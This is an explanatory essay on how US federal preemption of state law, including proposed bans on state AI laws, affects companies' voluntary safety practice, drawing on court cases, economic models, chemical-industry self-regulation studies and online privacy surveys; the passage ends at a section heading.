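# Does federal preemption freeze or foster voluntary AI safety practice?

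## What is federal preemption, and when does it leave a regulatory gap?

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. In the United States, both Congress and the fifty state legislatures can regulate most industries, so a company may face two sets of rules on the same subject. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause settles conflicts between them by making federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binding state judges to it. Preemption shapes the rules for drugs, banking, air travel, car safety and tobacco, among other industries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress. Supporters usually argue that national companies need uniform rules and that federal agencies have more expertise. Opponents answer that states can try out policies and are closer to voters, and that state courts compensate people injured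 by products.

When federal law removes state rules, companies may be left with few binding rules. A regulatory gap is a period when a subject has no state rules, either because Congress has blocked them or because no state has made any, and no federal rule of similar substance applies. During a gap, companies rely largely on voluntary safety practice, meaning measures they adopt although no law requires them. This matters for artificial intelligence because Congress has considered barring state AI laws, though as of December 2026 no federal statute preempts them.

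### How federal law displaces state law

In express preemption, a clause in a federal statute displaces state law, and the clause's wording determines how much. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars state laws "related to" an airline's prices, routes or services. The Supreme Court reads that phrase broadly, and in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) it held that states could not enforce even their own guidelines on how airlines advertise fares. The Federal Railroad Safety Act is narrower, letting states regulate a subject until a federal rule "covering" it exists. After a collision at a railroad crossing, the Court held that the claim that the train had gone too fast was preempted because federal rules set maximum speeds. It let the claim about inadequate warning devices proceed because the federal rules did not substantially deal with them.

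Courts infer field preemption, even without an express preemption clause, when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly, or the federal interest is so dominant, that no room remains for the states. Nuclear safety is the standard example, but preemption is limited even there. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) points out that courts read the Atomic Energy Act to displace state laws on the construction and operation of nuclear plants and laws motivated by radiation concerns, but to leave many other state laws on those plants in force.

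Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when the state law obstructs a federal goal. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), federal law forbade makers of generic drugs to change an approved label, while a state's injury law in effect required a stronger warning, so the Supreme Court held that federal law overrode the state requirement.

Courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently, and that lower courts disagree on whether it still applies to express preemption clauses. A company can therefore spend years not knowing whether a state law binds it.

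Floor preemption sets a federal minimum and lets states require more, while ceiling preemption bars states from requiring more than the federal rule does. Ceilings often take the form of a ban on state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, and the Supreme Court enforces such clauses even where a company could easily comply with both state and federal requirements. Floors often rest on a savings clause, a provision that protects some state law from preemption, although its effect depends heavily on the exact words, according to the one-page summary by Duke Sanford (2022), Duke University's public policy school. A state can turn a company's voluntary measure into a duty for the whole industry under a floor but not under a ceiling, where everything above the federal rule stays voluntary unless Congress or a federal agency acts.

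### Five situations

Preemption also differs in what Congress puts in place of the state rules, and in whether it happens at all.

| Situation | State rules | Federal rule | Regulatory gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption with a federal replacement | Blocked | In force | Only if the federal rule is much weaker |
| Preemption without a replacement | Blocked | None | Yes |
| Preemption threatened or contested | In force, with an uncertain future | Little or none | Not in law, though companies may expect one |
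| Preemption attempted and defeated | As before | As before | Only where states had no rules |
| No preemption and no law | None | None | Yes |

The nutrition label on American packaged food came from a federal law that preempted state rules and replaced them with national ones. In the late 1980s many states were considering labelling bills, and food manufacturers lobbied Congress for a single national rule. The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 gave them one. Under the clause now in the U.S. Code (2023), no state may keep a nutrition-labelling requirement that is "not identical" to the federal requirement. The clause sets a ceiling, but Congress avoided a regulatory gap by preempting state nutrition-label rules only when the federal regulations took effect. For six other kinds of labelling rule, such as those on misleading containers, Congress first ordered a study of whether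 the federal government was adequately implementing its own law.

States also kept some power. They could ask for exemptions to meet a particular information need, and the preemption clause did not cover food safety warnings. They could also bring cases under the federal rules if they first notified the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the agency was not already acting. The Institute of Medicine's *Food Labeling* (1992), the report of the study Congress had ordered, found that most states could not name a specific rule they feared losing on the six subjects. Some states and consumer groups worried more about enforcement and the exemption process.

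Even this law left some practices voluntary. For raw produce and fish, the U.S. Congress told the government to issue voluntary guidelines for retailers, with mandatory regulations as the alternative. Grocers therefore had reason to expect regulation if they ignored the guidelines.

A replacement can also be so weak that a gap opens anyway. In 2014, Vermont passed a law that required labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a statute that barred such state laws and replaced them with a far weaker federal standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) describe this case in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a history of preemption for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They conclude that Congress does not typically preempt state law without supplying a federal rule, and that working out the federal rule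 often helps to show which state powers to preempt. Their evidence is a set of histories (air travel, food, car emissions, drugs and nuclear power), so it supports "typically" but does not give a rate. It suggests that clear cases of preemption without a replacement will be scarce, as will evidence about how companies behave in them.

Airlines are the best-known exception. In 1978 Congress cut back federal control of fares and routes and barred the states from regulating them instead, because it wanted competition to set them. Bullock stresses that this bar was narrow, since state laws on airlines' liability for damaged luggage, airport zoning and pilot licensing survived. Yet such deregulation can also remove protective rules. Under a similar clause for trucking, enacted in 1994, the Supreme Court struck down a state requirement that tobacco sellers use delivery firms that checked who received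 the package.

Whether Congress may block state rules without replacing them is partly a constitutional question. *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) concerned a federal provision that forbade states to authorize sports betting. The Supreme Court held that this was not preemption, because Congress may regulate private actors but may not give orders to state legislatures. The provision gave betting businesses no rights and placed no restrictions on them; it only restricted what states could enact. Fu and Phillips-Robins take the case to mean that Congress must create an accompanying federal scheme whenever it bars state law. The opinion requires less. It treats the airline clause as valid because the clause gives airlines "a federal right to engage in certain conduct" free of state rules. By that reasoning, Congress could probably give AI developers a right to operate free of certain state laws without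 writing any safety rules, if it worded the statute well enough.

Companies can also face the prospect of preemption before it takes effect. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but an executive order cannot preempt state law by itself. The law firm Steptoe explains in its memo *Executive Order on AI* that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, whereas an executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. The Brennan Center, a policy institute that opposes the order, adds in *Trump’s AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) that the Justice Department must base any suit against a state on a federal statute or a constitutional provision. Sehgal (2026) told Vermont legislators in *AI Executive Order Presentation* that an agency regulation can preempt state law. But the agency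 needs authority from Congress, and courts no longer defer to an agency's own reading of the statutes it administers. An order can therefore lead to lawsuits and rulemaking, but state law still binds companies in the meantime. The dispute was continuing in late November 2026, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that the advocacy group EPIC had opposed every federal preemption move since December 2025.

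Congress has also tried to preempt state AI law and failed. In May 2025, the House passed a moratorium that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without supplying a federal rule. Its sponsors later cut the term to five years, added an exception for laws that apply to all technologies alike, and tied the ban to federal broadband money. The Senate removed it on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1, according to Hung's *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (2026). Congress then declined to put a similar ban in the annual defence bill, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State* (2026).

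A defeat like this changes no law, but it may change the regulatory threat, which is how likely companies think it is that a government will bind them. A 99–1 vote suggests that states will keep legislating, which could raise the threat, but repeated attempts at preemption suggest that state laws may not last, which could lower it.

Finally, a gap can exist without preemption because nobody has legislated. Companies that ran voluntary online privacy programmes between 1997 and 2008 worked largely under such conditions. As with preemption without a replacement, neither the states nor the federal government imposes a rule. The threat of regulation is different, though, because any state can still act next year, whereas after preemption only the federal government can.

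### What still binds a company inside a gap

Even when no safety statute applies to a company, people injured by its product can often sue under state common law, the rules that judges have built up case by case. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court let such claims over a drug's label proceed, although the federal government had regulated drug labels for more than a century. But federal law sometimes blocks these suits. The generic drug maker in *Bartlett* avoided liability this way, and in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) federal car-safety rules displaced injury claims that the statute's own preemption clause did not expressly cover. How much pressure injury suits put on companies therefore depends on the particular statute.

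Federal preemption displaces only state law, so foreign law still applies. A company that sells in the European Union must follow European rules there whatever Congress does, and may find it cheaper to run one safety process everywhere.

Contract claims also survive preemption in many cases. A passenger paid an airline $15 to carry her bag, which arrived a day late, and sued when the airline kept the money. The law firm Severson & Werson reports that in 2017 the federal appeals court for the western states held that the Airline Deregulation Act did not preempt her claim for breach of contract. In *Morales*, the same statute stopped states from policing fare advertisements. It kept states from setting an airline's duties but still let a customer enforce a duty the airline had set for itself.

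The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, can also enforce a promise. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and because it is a federal law, preempting state law does not affect it. The agency treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices.

A voluntary safety measure can become enforceable once a company advertises it. Suppose an AI company announces that outside experts test each of its models before release, and then releases a model that no outsider has tested. Although no law required the testing, the FTC can allege deception, and a business customer whose contract repeats the promise can sue for breach.

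This kind of enforcement holds a company to the promise it made, however modest, and usually leaves it free to make a smaller promise next time. "We test every model" is easier to enforce than "we aim to test models where appropriate", so a careful lawyer may prefer the second. Enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. The law firm ZwillGen observes that the December 2025 order described state rules against algorithmic discrimination as forcing deception, whereas earlier FTC guidance had treated biased algorithms as a legal risk for companies.

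### Four outcomes

A regulatory gap, or the threat of one, can affect companies' safety practices in several ways. The examples here are invented and concern a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) and its safety framework (its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them).

- **Freeze:** the company keeps its existing practices but does not improve them. It runs the same tests for biological weapons knowledge three years in a row, although its models have become far more capable.
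- **Weaken:** the company deletes commitments, makes them conditional or stops carrying them out. "We will not release such a model" becomes "we may delay release, depending on what competitors do".
- **Foster:** practice becomes broader or stricter without a legal requirement. The company starts paying outside experts to look for dangers that its own staff may have missed.
- **Standardize:** companies converge on the same practices, which may be stricter or looser than what each did before. Five developers that each had a different test for cyberattack skills agree to use one.

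Standardizing can coincide with any of the other three. If the five developers choose the most demanding test, the other four improve, and standardizing has fostered better practice. If they choose the easiest, the developer that had the hardest test has weakened its own. If they agree on a test that is good enough at the time and never update it, they have both standardized and frozen practice. A common standard is therefore poor evidence of safer practice until someone compares it with what each company did before.

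## Why would a company keep a safety practice that no law requires?

A company that tests its products more than the law requires pays for staff and equipment, and it may reach the market later than a rival that tests less. It may do the extra testing anyway because it hopes to prevent new legislation, earn lenient treatment from a future regulator, avoid lawsuits, or please its customers and staff. Federal preemption weakens some of these motives but not others, so its effect on a company depends largely on which motives the company had before.

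### Heading off a law

People who want a stricter law have to organise, hire experts and lobby. The economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett argued in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000) that companies can exploit this cost by volunteering just enough restraint to make a campaign not worthwhile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a citizens' group would gain 10 from a strict law and have to spend 6 to get it passed. If companies do nothing, the group campaigns. If they voluntarily give the group 4 of the 10, the law would add only 6, and the group has no reason to campaign. Preemption makes campaigning harder, because the group can no longer begin in the most receptive state and has to persuade Congress. If that costs 9, companies need to volunteer only 1.

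Seen from the company's side, the argument reduces to a simple rule. A company adopts a measure if the measure costs less than

(p₀ − p₁) × L + b

Here p₀ is the chance of a law if the company does nothing, p₁ is the chance if it adopts the measure, L is what the law would cost the company, and b is everything else the company gains, such as new customers or fewer lawsuits. In the table's example, which again uses invented numbers, the law would cost 100. The company is considering a new measure that costs 20, and it already runs an older one that costs 5 to maintain. Each measure alone would lower the chance of a law by the same amount.

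| Situation | p₀ | p₁ | b | Value of the measure | New measure (cost 20) | Old measure (cost 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States free to legislate | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 30 | Built | Kept |
| States preempted, federal law possible | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0 | 6 | Not built | Kept |
| States preempted, federal law very unlikely | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | Not built | Dropped |
| States preempted, federal law possible, other benefits | 0.10 | 0.04 | 15 | 21 | Built | Kept |

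While a federal law is still possible, the company keeps its existing safety measure but adds no new one, so practice freezes. Once a federal law becomes very unlikely, the company drops the existing measure too, and practice weakens. But if customers or courts reward the new measure by 15, the company builds it despite preemption. The same act of Congress can therefore have opposite effects on a company that sells to hospitals that insist on safety testing and one that sells to people who never ask about it.

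Under the rule, a measure is worth more the further it lowers the chance of a law. If states were almost certain to legislate whatever companies did, with a chance of 0.95 without the measure and 0.93 with it, the measure would be worth only 2. If the decision moved to Congress, and the chances there were 0.40 and 0.10, the measure would be worth 30. A company that had no hope of satisfying fifty legislatures might try to satisfy one, and preemption would then foster voluntary practice.

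Companies may also react before Congress acts. Suppose a company thinks preemption is as likely to pass as to fail, and expects the chances in the table's top row if it fails and those in the row below if it passes. The new measure is then worth 18, the average of 30 and 6, so the company will not spend 20 on it, even though every state law is still in force. If the company can postpone the decision until Congress has voted, it has a further reason to wait.

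Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested their argument on American companies' reported releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation, since larger groups can organise campaigns more easily, and found that companies cut releases more where membership was higher. That fits the theory, but members of conservation groups also buy products, bring lawsuits and complain to local newspapers. Part of the effect the economists attributed to the threat of law may therefore belong in b, which preemption would leave largely intact.

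Companies that respond to a threat of regulation may do no more than they must. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) models two companies that compete for an investor's money and choose how accurate their public reports will be, from 0.5 (no better than a coin toss) to 1 (always right). The companies prefer less accurate reports, because an accurate report of bad news sends the investor elsewhere. Suppose an investment has an even chance of paying back 3 for every 1 invested or nothing, while a safe asset pays back 1. By the paper's formula, the investor leaves after a bad report only if such reports are right more than two-thirds of the time, so a company with less accurate reports loses nothing by issuing a bad one.

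In the model, companies report more accurately when a regulator can impose accurate reporting at some cost. For risky investments, they disclose just enough that regulation would bring the investor no net gain, so they must disclose more when regulation costs less. Preemption removes the states as possible regulators and leaves only the slower federal route, so by this reasoning companies could disclose less and still avoid a rule. With less risky investments, however, one company may disclose everything while the other discloses little, and the investor then does better than under regulation.

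Suijs and Wielhouwer also give cases where the threat of regulation led firms to act, but not enough. In the early 1990s the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, pressed companies to report what they might owe for environmental damage. Reporting improved but stayed inadequate, and more rules followed in 1996. In 2007 a former head of the agency warned hedge funds that if they did not regulate themselves, the government would. The funds did not do enough, and Congress included them in the Dodd-Frank Act, its overhaul of financial regulation after the 2008 crisis.

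### How little is enough

If companies adopt safety measures partly to reduce demand for a law, the quality of those measures depends on what it takes to reduce that demand. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on three groups that often press for environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. They asked people how strongly they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, then described a voluntary effort by the companies and asked again. Fairly modest efforts reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups.

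The researchers varied how much companies promised and how many took part. In the packaging example, either half of the companies or all of them promised containers with either 30% or 70% recycled content. The number of companies taking part mattered more. Malhotra (2019) reported that, in simulations based on the results, the side favouring regulation dominated in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when the whole industry made the 30% promise, and 4% when it made the 70% promise. The weaker promise thus produced about four-fifths of the reduction that the stronger one did. He concluded that greenwashing, meaning a show of environmental concern with little behind it, may work if a whole industry does it.

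This suggests that the threat of law pushes companies to adopt a common safety standard, and that the standard may be low. In Malhotra's simulations, once every company has joined, a shallow promise adds 52 percentage points of protection and a more demanding one adds only 12 more. Companies that want Congress to override state laws have a similar incentive while Congress is deciding, because legislators who believe that an industry polices itself may see less need for state laws. After preemption passes, these companies have less to gain from keeping the promise.

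The experiments measured what people said they supported shortly after reading about a voluntary effort. In a real campaign, opponents would have time to point out how little the company has promised. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* describes the experiments as a notable exception in a literature that has mostly ignored how company promises change voters' preferences, so there are few other results to check them against.

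### Rivals who do not take part

A law usually binds a whole industry, so a company that helps prevent one also helps its rivals. Suppose each of five companies would lose 100 under a law. If all five adopt a measure that costs each of them 20, the chance of the law falls from 0.50 to 0.20, with each company contributing 0.06 to the drop. Each company then spends 20 and gains 30. But a company's own participation brings it a benefit of only 6 for that 20, and it benefits from the other four's efforts whether or not it takes part. Each company therefore has a reason to free-ride, leaving the work to the others. The findings on breadth change this slightly. If the public cares mainly about whether every company has joined, the last one to decide has a great deal of influence, and its rivals have good reason to press it to join.

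Competition also adds to the cost. If a safety test delays a product by two months, the company may lose customers to a rival that skips the test. It can therefore sincerely want stricter practice and still avoid it. A state law could solve this problem by requiring the test of everyone who sells in the state. Preemption removes that option, so the company must persuade Congress or reach an agreement with its rivals.

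Companies usually make such agreements through trade associations. Nash observes that associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public and the government regard as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists adverse selection, moral hazard and free-riding as problems with joint codes. Adverse selection means the worst performers join to look respectable. Moral hazard means members sign the code and then skimp on the work because nobody checks.

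The most closely studied code is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association launched in 1989. Favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14% over the 1980s, and an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The association made the code a condition of membership. The code contained ten principles and more than a hundred management practices, but did not specify how much pollution a company had to cut. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members graded their own progress each year, no outsider had to check the grades, and in its first decade the association expelled nobody for failing to comply.

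*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, tested the code using data on the toxic releases that 3,606 chemical plants reported to the federal government between 1987 and 1996. The plants belonged to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, as adverse selection would suggest. Members then improved more slowly than non-members.

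That second finding is weaker than it looks, because King and Lenox found no significant effect in either direction when they compared each company with itself over time to remove lasting differences between companies. Only companies that joined or left after 1990 could reveal an effect in that comparison, and there were few of them. The industry's toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half over the period, and the decline sped up after 1990, though only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, Responsible Care fostered better practice mainly among companies that had not signed up.

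Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, repeated the test on 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001 and accounted more carefully for the fact that companies choose whether to join. For companies with several plants, they predicted membership partly from conditions at the other plants. Strict rules at a plant in New Jersey, for example, might make it cheaper for the parent company to adopt the code without directly changing emissions at its Louisiana plant. They found no reduction in pollution at members' plants compared with similar nonmember plants. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee was 7 to 9% higher, roughly equal to a year's reduction at the average plant, which was cutting that figure by about 6% a year.

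The industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The studies therefore describe an earlier version without inspection or penalties, and the later one might have done better. In the same article, Lenox credited the industry's overall improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. Federal and state governments remained free to regulate chemical plants further throughout this period, so Responsible Care had whatever help the threat of law could give, but its members still did not outperform non-members.

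### Regulators, courts and customers

A company that expects regulation eventually may keep a voluntary safety practice to build a good record with its future regulator. If compliance would be expensive for the company, a record of honest effort may earn it more time or a milder rule, but its effort may slacken once the rule arrives and the record can no longer help. A company that can comply cheaply may instead want to prove that a strict rule is practical, so that its rivals face higher costs. Both motives depend on the company expecting regulation. Under a permanent federal bar on state law, regulation could come only from Congress or federal agencies. Under a five-year moratorium, states could legislate again when it ends, but a company that plans two years ahead may not care.

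The threat of a lawsuit can lead a company to make a better product even when no agency enforces a rule. Volden and Wiseman (2012), in *Governmental Regulation and Self-Regulation*, modelled a company that chooses between making a high-quality and a low-quality product when the government can set a standard but not enforce it. If nobody can tell the two products apart and nobody can sue, the company makes the low-quality one, whatever the standard. It makes the high-quality one when a court could impose a large penalty, when low-quality products are likely to cause disasters, and when the company cares a good deal about future sales.

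Even the unenforced standard has some effect in Volden and Wiseman's model. Buyers pay a premium for quality when they can see it, and Volden and Wiseman assume that this premium doubles if the government has declared high quality to be the norm. A company will then bear higher costs to provide it. On that assumption, a state's safety guidelines can support voluntary practice just by setting buyers' expectations, and preemption that removes the guidelines would reduce the reward for meeting them.

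Whether preemption also removes lawsuits depends on the statute, as the Supreme Court's decisions on drug labels and car safety showed. If injured people can still sue, the risk of lawsuits remains a reason for safety and is part of b. If they cannot, both b and the threat of new law shrink. Researchers have studied this second case among makers of medical devices and aircraft that gained protection from some suits.

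Fear of lawsuits can also discourage safety work. A company that looks for dangers and records what it finds gives an injured customer's lawyer proof that it knew about them. In a well-known 1995 case, a New York court exposed the online service Prodigy to liability for its users' posts partly because it had tried to moderate them. Records can also help a company, and King and Lenox point out that a company accused of negligence can cite its membership of an industry code to argue that it followed accepted practice. Preemption that blocks lawsuits would remove the risk of keeping records, and companies might then test and document more. Preemption that blocks only safety statutes would leave that risk in place while removing the threat of legislation that gave companies a reason to keep records. The narrower kind could therefore do more to discourage testing and documentation, although it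 leaves injured people better protected.

Companies prefer to cite customers and staff as their reason for keeping a voluntary safety practice. A good reputation is supposed to help a company sell its products and recruit, and preemption does not affect either benefit. However, Malhotra (2019) notes some evidence that shoppers are sensitive to price and not very interested in corporate responsibility. Buyers also cannot reward a safety practice they cannot see, so reputation is probably a stronger motive when the customer is a large organisation that can ask questions before it signs a contract.

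Activists can make up for some of what individual buyers miss. Egorov and Harstad (2017, *Private Politics and Public Regulation*) modelled a company, a group of activists who can organise a boycott, and a regulator who may or may not be active. With an active regulator, the company regulates itself to forestall an official rule, and the activists use boycotts to make the rule more likely. Without one, the company regulates itself to avoid or end a boycott. Preemption without a federal replacement resembles a move from the first situation to the second. Pressure would then come from campaigners instead of legislators, and companies without a well-known brand might feel very little of it. The published version adds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay.

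### Being threatened and being watched

The threat of a new law may persuade a company to make a promise but not to keep it. Short and Toffel studied this problem in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), using hundreds of American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency, which enforces that law, reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations and promise to keep auditing themselves. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's summary, self-auditing plants complied better when regulators watched them closely, but plants that had begun auditing themselves only after the agency threatened to punish them did not improve.

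Short argues that coercion turns self-regulation into a game of cat and mouse, and that lasting voluntary effort needs some willingness to do the right thing for its own sake. But companies that act only under threat were probably the least willing to begin with, so the results may partly reflect differences between the companies in each group. Volden and Wiseman cite earlier work by the same two researchers, which found that companies were more likely to start voluntary audits after recent enforcement against them. Together, the findings suggest that threats lead companies to make more promises and that inspection makes companies more likely to keep them.

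The threat in this research also differs from the one in the economists' models. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modeled the prospect of a new law for everyone. Short and Toffel studied warnings to particular companies that were already breaking an existing law, and they separated those warnings from routine surveillance such as inspections. Preemption can remove the prospect of new state laws while leaving federal inspectors at work, and companies might then keep their existing promises reasonably well. But when Congress blocks state law and supplies nothing in its place, state inspections under the blocked laws end too, so companies lose the reminder to keep their promises as well as the reason to make them.

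American nuclear power shows that self-regulation can work with the states shut out, provided that a federal agency can step in. States may not regulate radiation safety, yet the industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, has a strong reputation. King and Lenox contrast it with the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, citing the political scientist Joseph Rees, who credited the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission was its "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which then inspected the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and weaker competition than the chemical industry, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the regulator.

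King and Lenox concluded that industry codes probably need penalties administered by "informed outsiders", who might be government inspectors, independent certifiers or journalists. But the outsiders' own incentives matter. In 2001 American bank regulators let private credit ratings influence how much capital banks had to hold against loans they had bundled into securities. According to Volden and Wiseman, banks could shop around for favourable ratings and ended up with too little capital when the loans failed. A safety auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits faces similar pressure.

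Evidence from the Netherlands is more encouraging about light supervision. Mendoza, Dekker and Wielhouwer (2019), in *Industry Self-regulation Under Government Intervention*, examined all 8,655 Dutch firms that sold or advised on financial products such as mortgages. Firms could join ordinary trade associations or an official self-regulatory organisation under more government control. Members of either kind broke the law less often than other firms. Voluntary steps such as requesting audits and attending workshops accounted for more of this difference in the trade associations than in the official organisation, which suggests that an industry body can encourage good practice without much government direction.

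All of these firms, however, answered to a financial regulator that could fine them or revoke their licences and required a detailed self-assessment from each of them every year. The study therefore compares stronger and weaker government involvement in industry bodies, under a law that bound every firm. The firms may also have differed before they joined, although the researchers matched similar firms to reduce that problem. The results are most relevant to preemption where a federal rule with real supervision replaces state rules.

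### A threat that broke an agreement

Removing a threat can occasionally help companies agree. Meyer (2012), in *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, used 18 interviews with people involved to study an attempt to design a common freight container for Europe. Transport companies used many incompatible containers, and the international shipping container fitted European pallets badly. In the mid-1990s, companies that combined road and rail transport began working on a design in a technical committee of CEN, the European standards body, and they reached a preliminary agreement by May 1997. The longer of their two containers could hold up to 33 pallets, against 25 in the comparable international one.

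In 2003 the European Commission, the EU's executive, tried to speed up the process by proposing to recognise the design as an official standard. It also hinted at further legislation to make companies use the design, without saying what the legislation would be. Road hauliers and shipping and barge operators that had ignored the committee now joined in, because they feared that a design they disliked might become compulsory. Barge operators complained that the new containers were so wide that many barges could carry only three side by side instead of four. The consensus collapsed, and the committee never called a vote. The theory of heading off regulation implies that companies should instead have rushed to adopt the design.

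The proposal also gave opponents new places to object. They persuaded the Council, which represents the member governments, to drop it from the agenda. The European Parliament endorsed it but made the container too narrow for the pallets it had been designed to hold. By the time the Commission withdrew the proposal in March 2008, officials who preferred a less interventionist policy had become dominant there. The Commission also relaxed the existing rules to allow a longer container that shipping companies wanted. Meyer (2013) concludes that the common belief that credible threats spur self-regulation needs refining.

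The rule for adopting a measure can cover this case if L varies between companies. A law requiring the new container would have helped the companies that designed it and hurt the barge operators, so the threat of such a law gave the two groups opposite aims. A law that would burden every company similarly should unite them, as in the chemical industry. The container case was also a single dispute over technical compatibility, which requires everyone to use the same thing, whereas companies can adopt different safety tests without inconveniencing each other. But safety standards do favour some companies over others, for instance when a large laboratory can easily afford a test that would ruin a small one.

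Meyer attributes the early progress to having only a few like-minded companies involved. Other companies stayed away because the work was expensive and the result would be voluntary. Preemption could recreate those conditions by assuring companies that no state will turn a voluntary standard into a legal duty. A small group of leading companies might then quickly agree on a common safety standard, which would suit the companies that wrote it.

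## What happened to online privacy practice when Congress did not act or overrode the states?

From the late 1990s until a California law took effect in 2004, most American websites that gathered personal data from adults had no privacy law written for them. Congress had not barred the states from acting, so preemption did not cause this gap. Congress has still not passed a general privacy law. Several surveys recorded what websites did as the threat of a federal law rose and then faded, which allows a rough check on the idea that companies keep up voluntary practice only while a law seems likely. In the same years Congress passed narrower privacy laws for credit reporting, children, banks and health care, and some of them limited what states could add.

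### The threat rises, 1998 to 2000

The FTC judged websites against four principles. A site should tell visitors what data it collects (notice), let them refuse further uses of it (choice), let them see and correct their data (access), and protect it (security). The agency could sue sites that broke their own privacy promises but could not require sites to make any.

Federal Trade Commission staff surveyed more than 1,400 sites in March 1998. A year later Mary Culnan, a professor at Georgetown University, ran two smaller surveys with industry funding. *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (Landesberg and Mazzarella, 1999) reported her results to Congress for the agency. The agency's staff surveyed sites again in early 2000 for *Privacy Online* (Federal Trade Commission, 2000). In the table, a disclosure is any statement about data, and a privacy policy is a fuller account of a site's practices.

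| Survey | Sites | Any disclosure | Privacy policy | Something on all four principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, 1998 | 674 | 14% | 2% | Not reported |
| Random sample, 1999 | 361 | 66% | 44% | 10% |
| Random sample, 2000 | 335 | 88% | 62% | 20% |
| Busiest sites, 1998 | 111 | 71% | 44% | Not reported |
| Busiest sites, 1999 | 100 | 93% | 81% | 22% |
| Busiest sites, 2000 | 91 | 100% | 97% | 42% |

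The random samples make the early progress look faster than it was. The 1998 sample came from a business directory that included sites regardless of traffic, Culnan's came from the 7,500 busiest servers, and the 2000 sample covered only sites with at least 39,000 visitors a month. Part of the jump in disclosure from 14% to 66% therefore reflects a move to busier sites, and Landesberg and Mazzarella warned against comparing the two figures directly. The figures for the busiest sites are more consistent, and they still show disclosure rising from 71% to 100% in two years.

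Posting a statement was also easy. In 2000 a site earned credit for a disclosure even if it said only that its order form was secure. For each of the four principles, staff checked whether a site claimed to follow it for at least some data, not whether the claim was true. Some policies promised not to share data and then listed many exceptions. Third-party cookies, small files that let an advertiser recognise the same visitor on many sites, were a harder test. Outsiders tried to place them at 57% of the random sample and 78% of the busiest sites. Only 22% of those sites in the random sample and 51% of those among the busiest told visitors about it.

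The FTC came to support a general online privacy law in stages. In 1998 it asked Congress to legislate only for children, and Congress passed a children's law within four months. For adults, the FTC urged companies to regulate themselves and gave Congress a model law to consider if they failed. In July 1999 it still thought legislation inappropriate. IBM, Microsoft and Disney had just announced that they would stop advertising on sites that ignored the principles, which put pressure on the free-riders that a voluntary scheme cannot reach. But in May 2000 the commissioners voted 3–2 to ask Congress to impose all four principles on every commercial site aimed at consumers, because the majority doubted that the rest of the market would follow its leaders.

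Orson Swindle argued in his *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* that the rise from 10% to 20% in the random sample understated the progress, because the 2000 survey had set a stricter test for notice and choice than Culnan's. On the closest comparison he could make, the share of sites that addressed all four principles had reached 25% in the random sample and 57% among the busiest sites. He also asked why the majority had not tried to learn what held the other sites back before it proposed a law.

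As the threat of legislation grew, companies quickly took inexpensive, visible steps such as posting a privacy policy, but moved more slowly on access and security. We would expect this from companies doing just enough to prevent a law, but also from companies worried about sales. In one poll, 57% of internet users had at some time avoided a shopping site because they were unsure how it would use their data. The surveys cannot separate the two motives because both were growing stronger at once.

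### The call for a law fades

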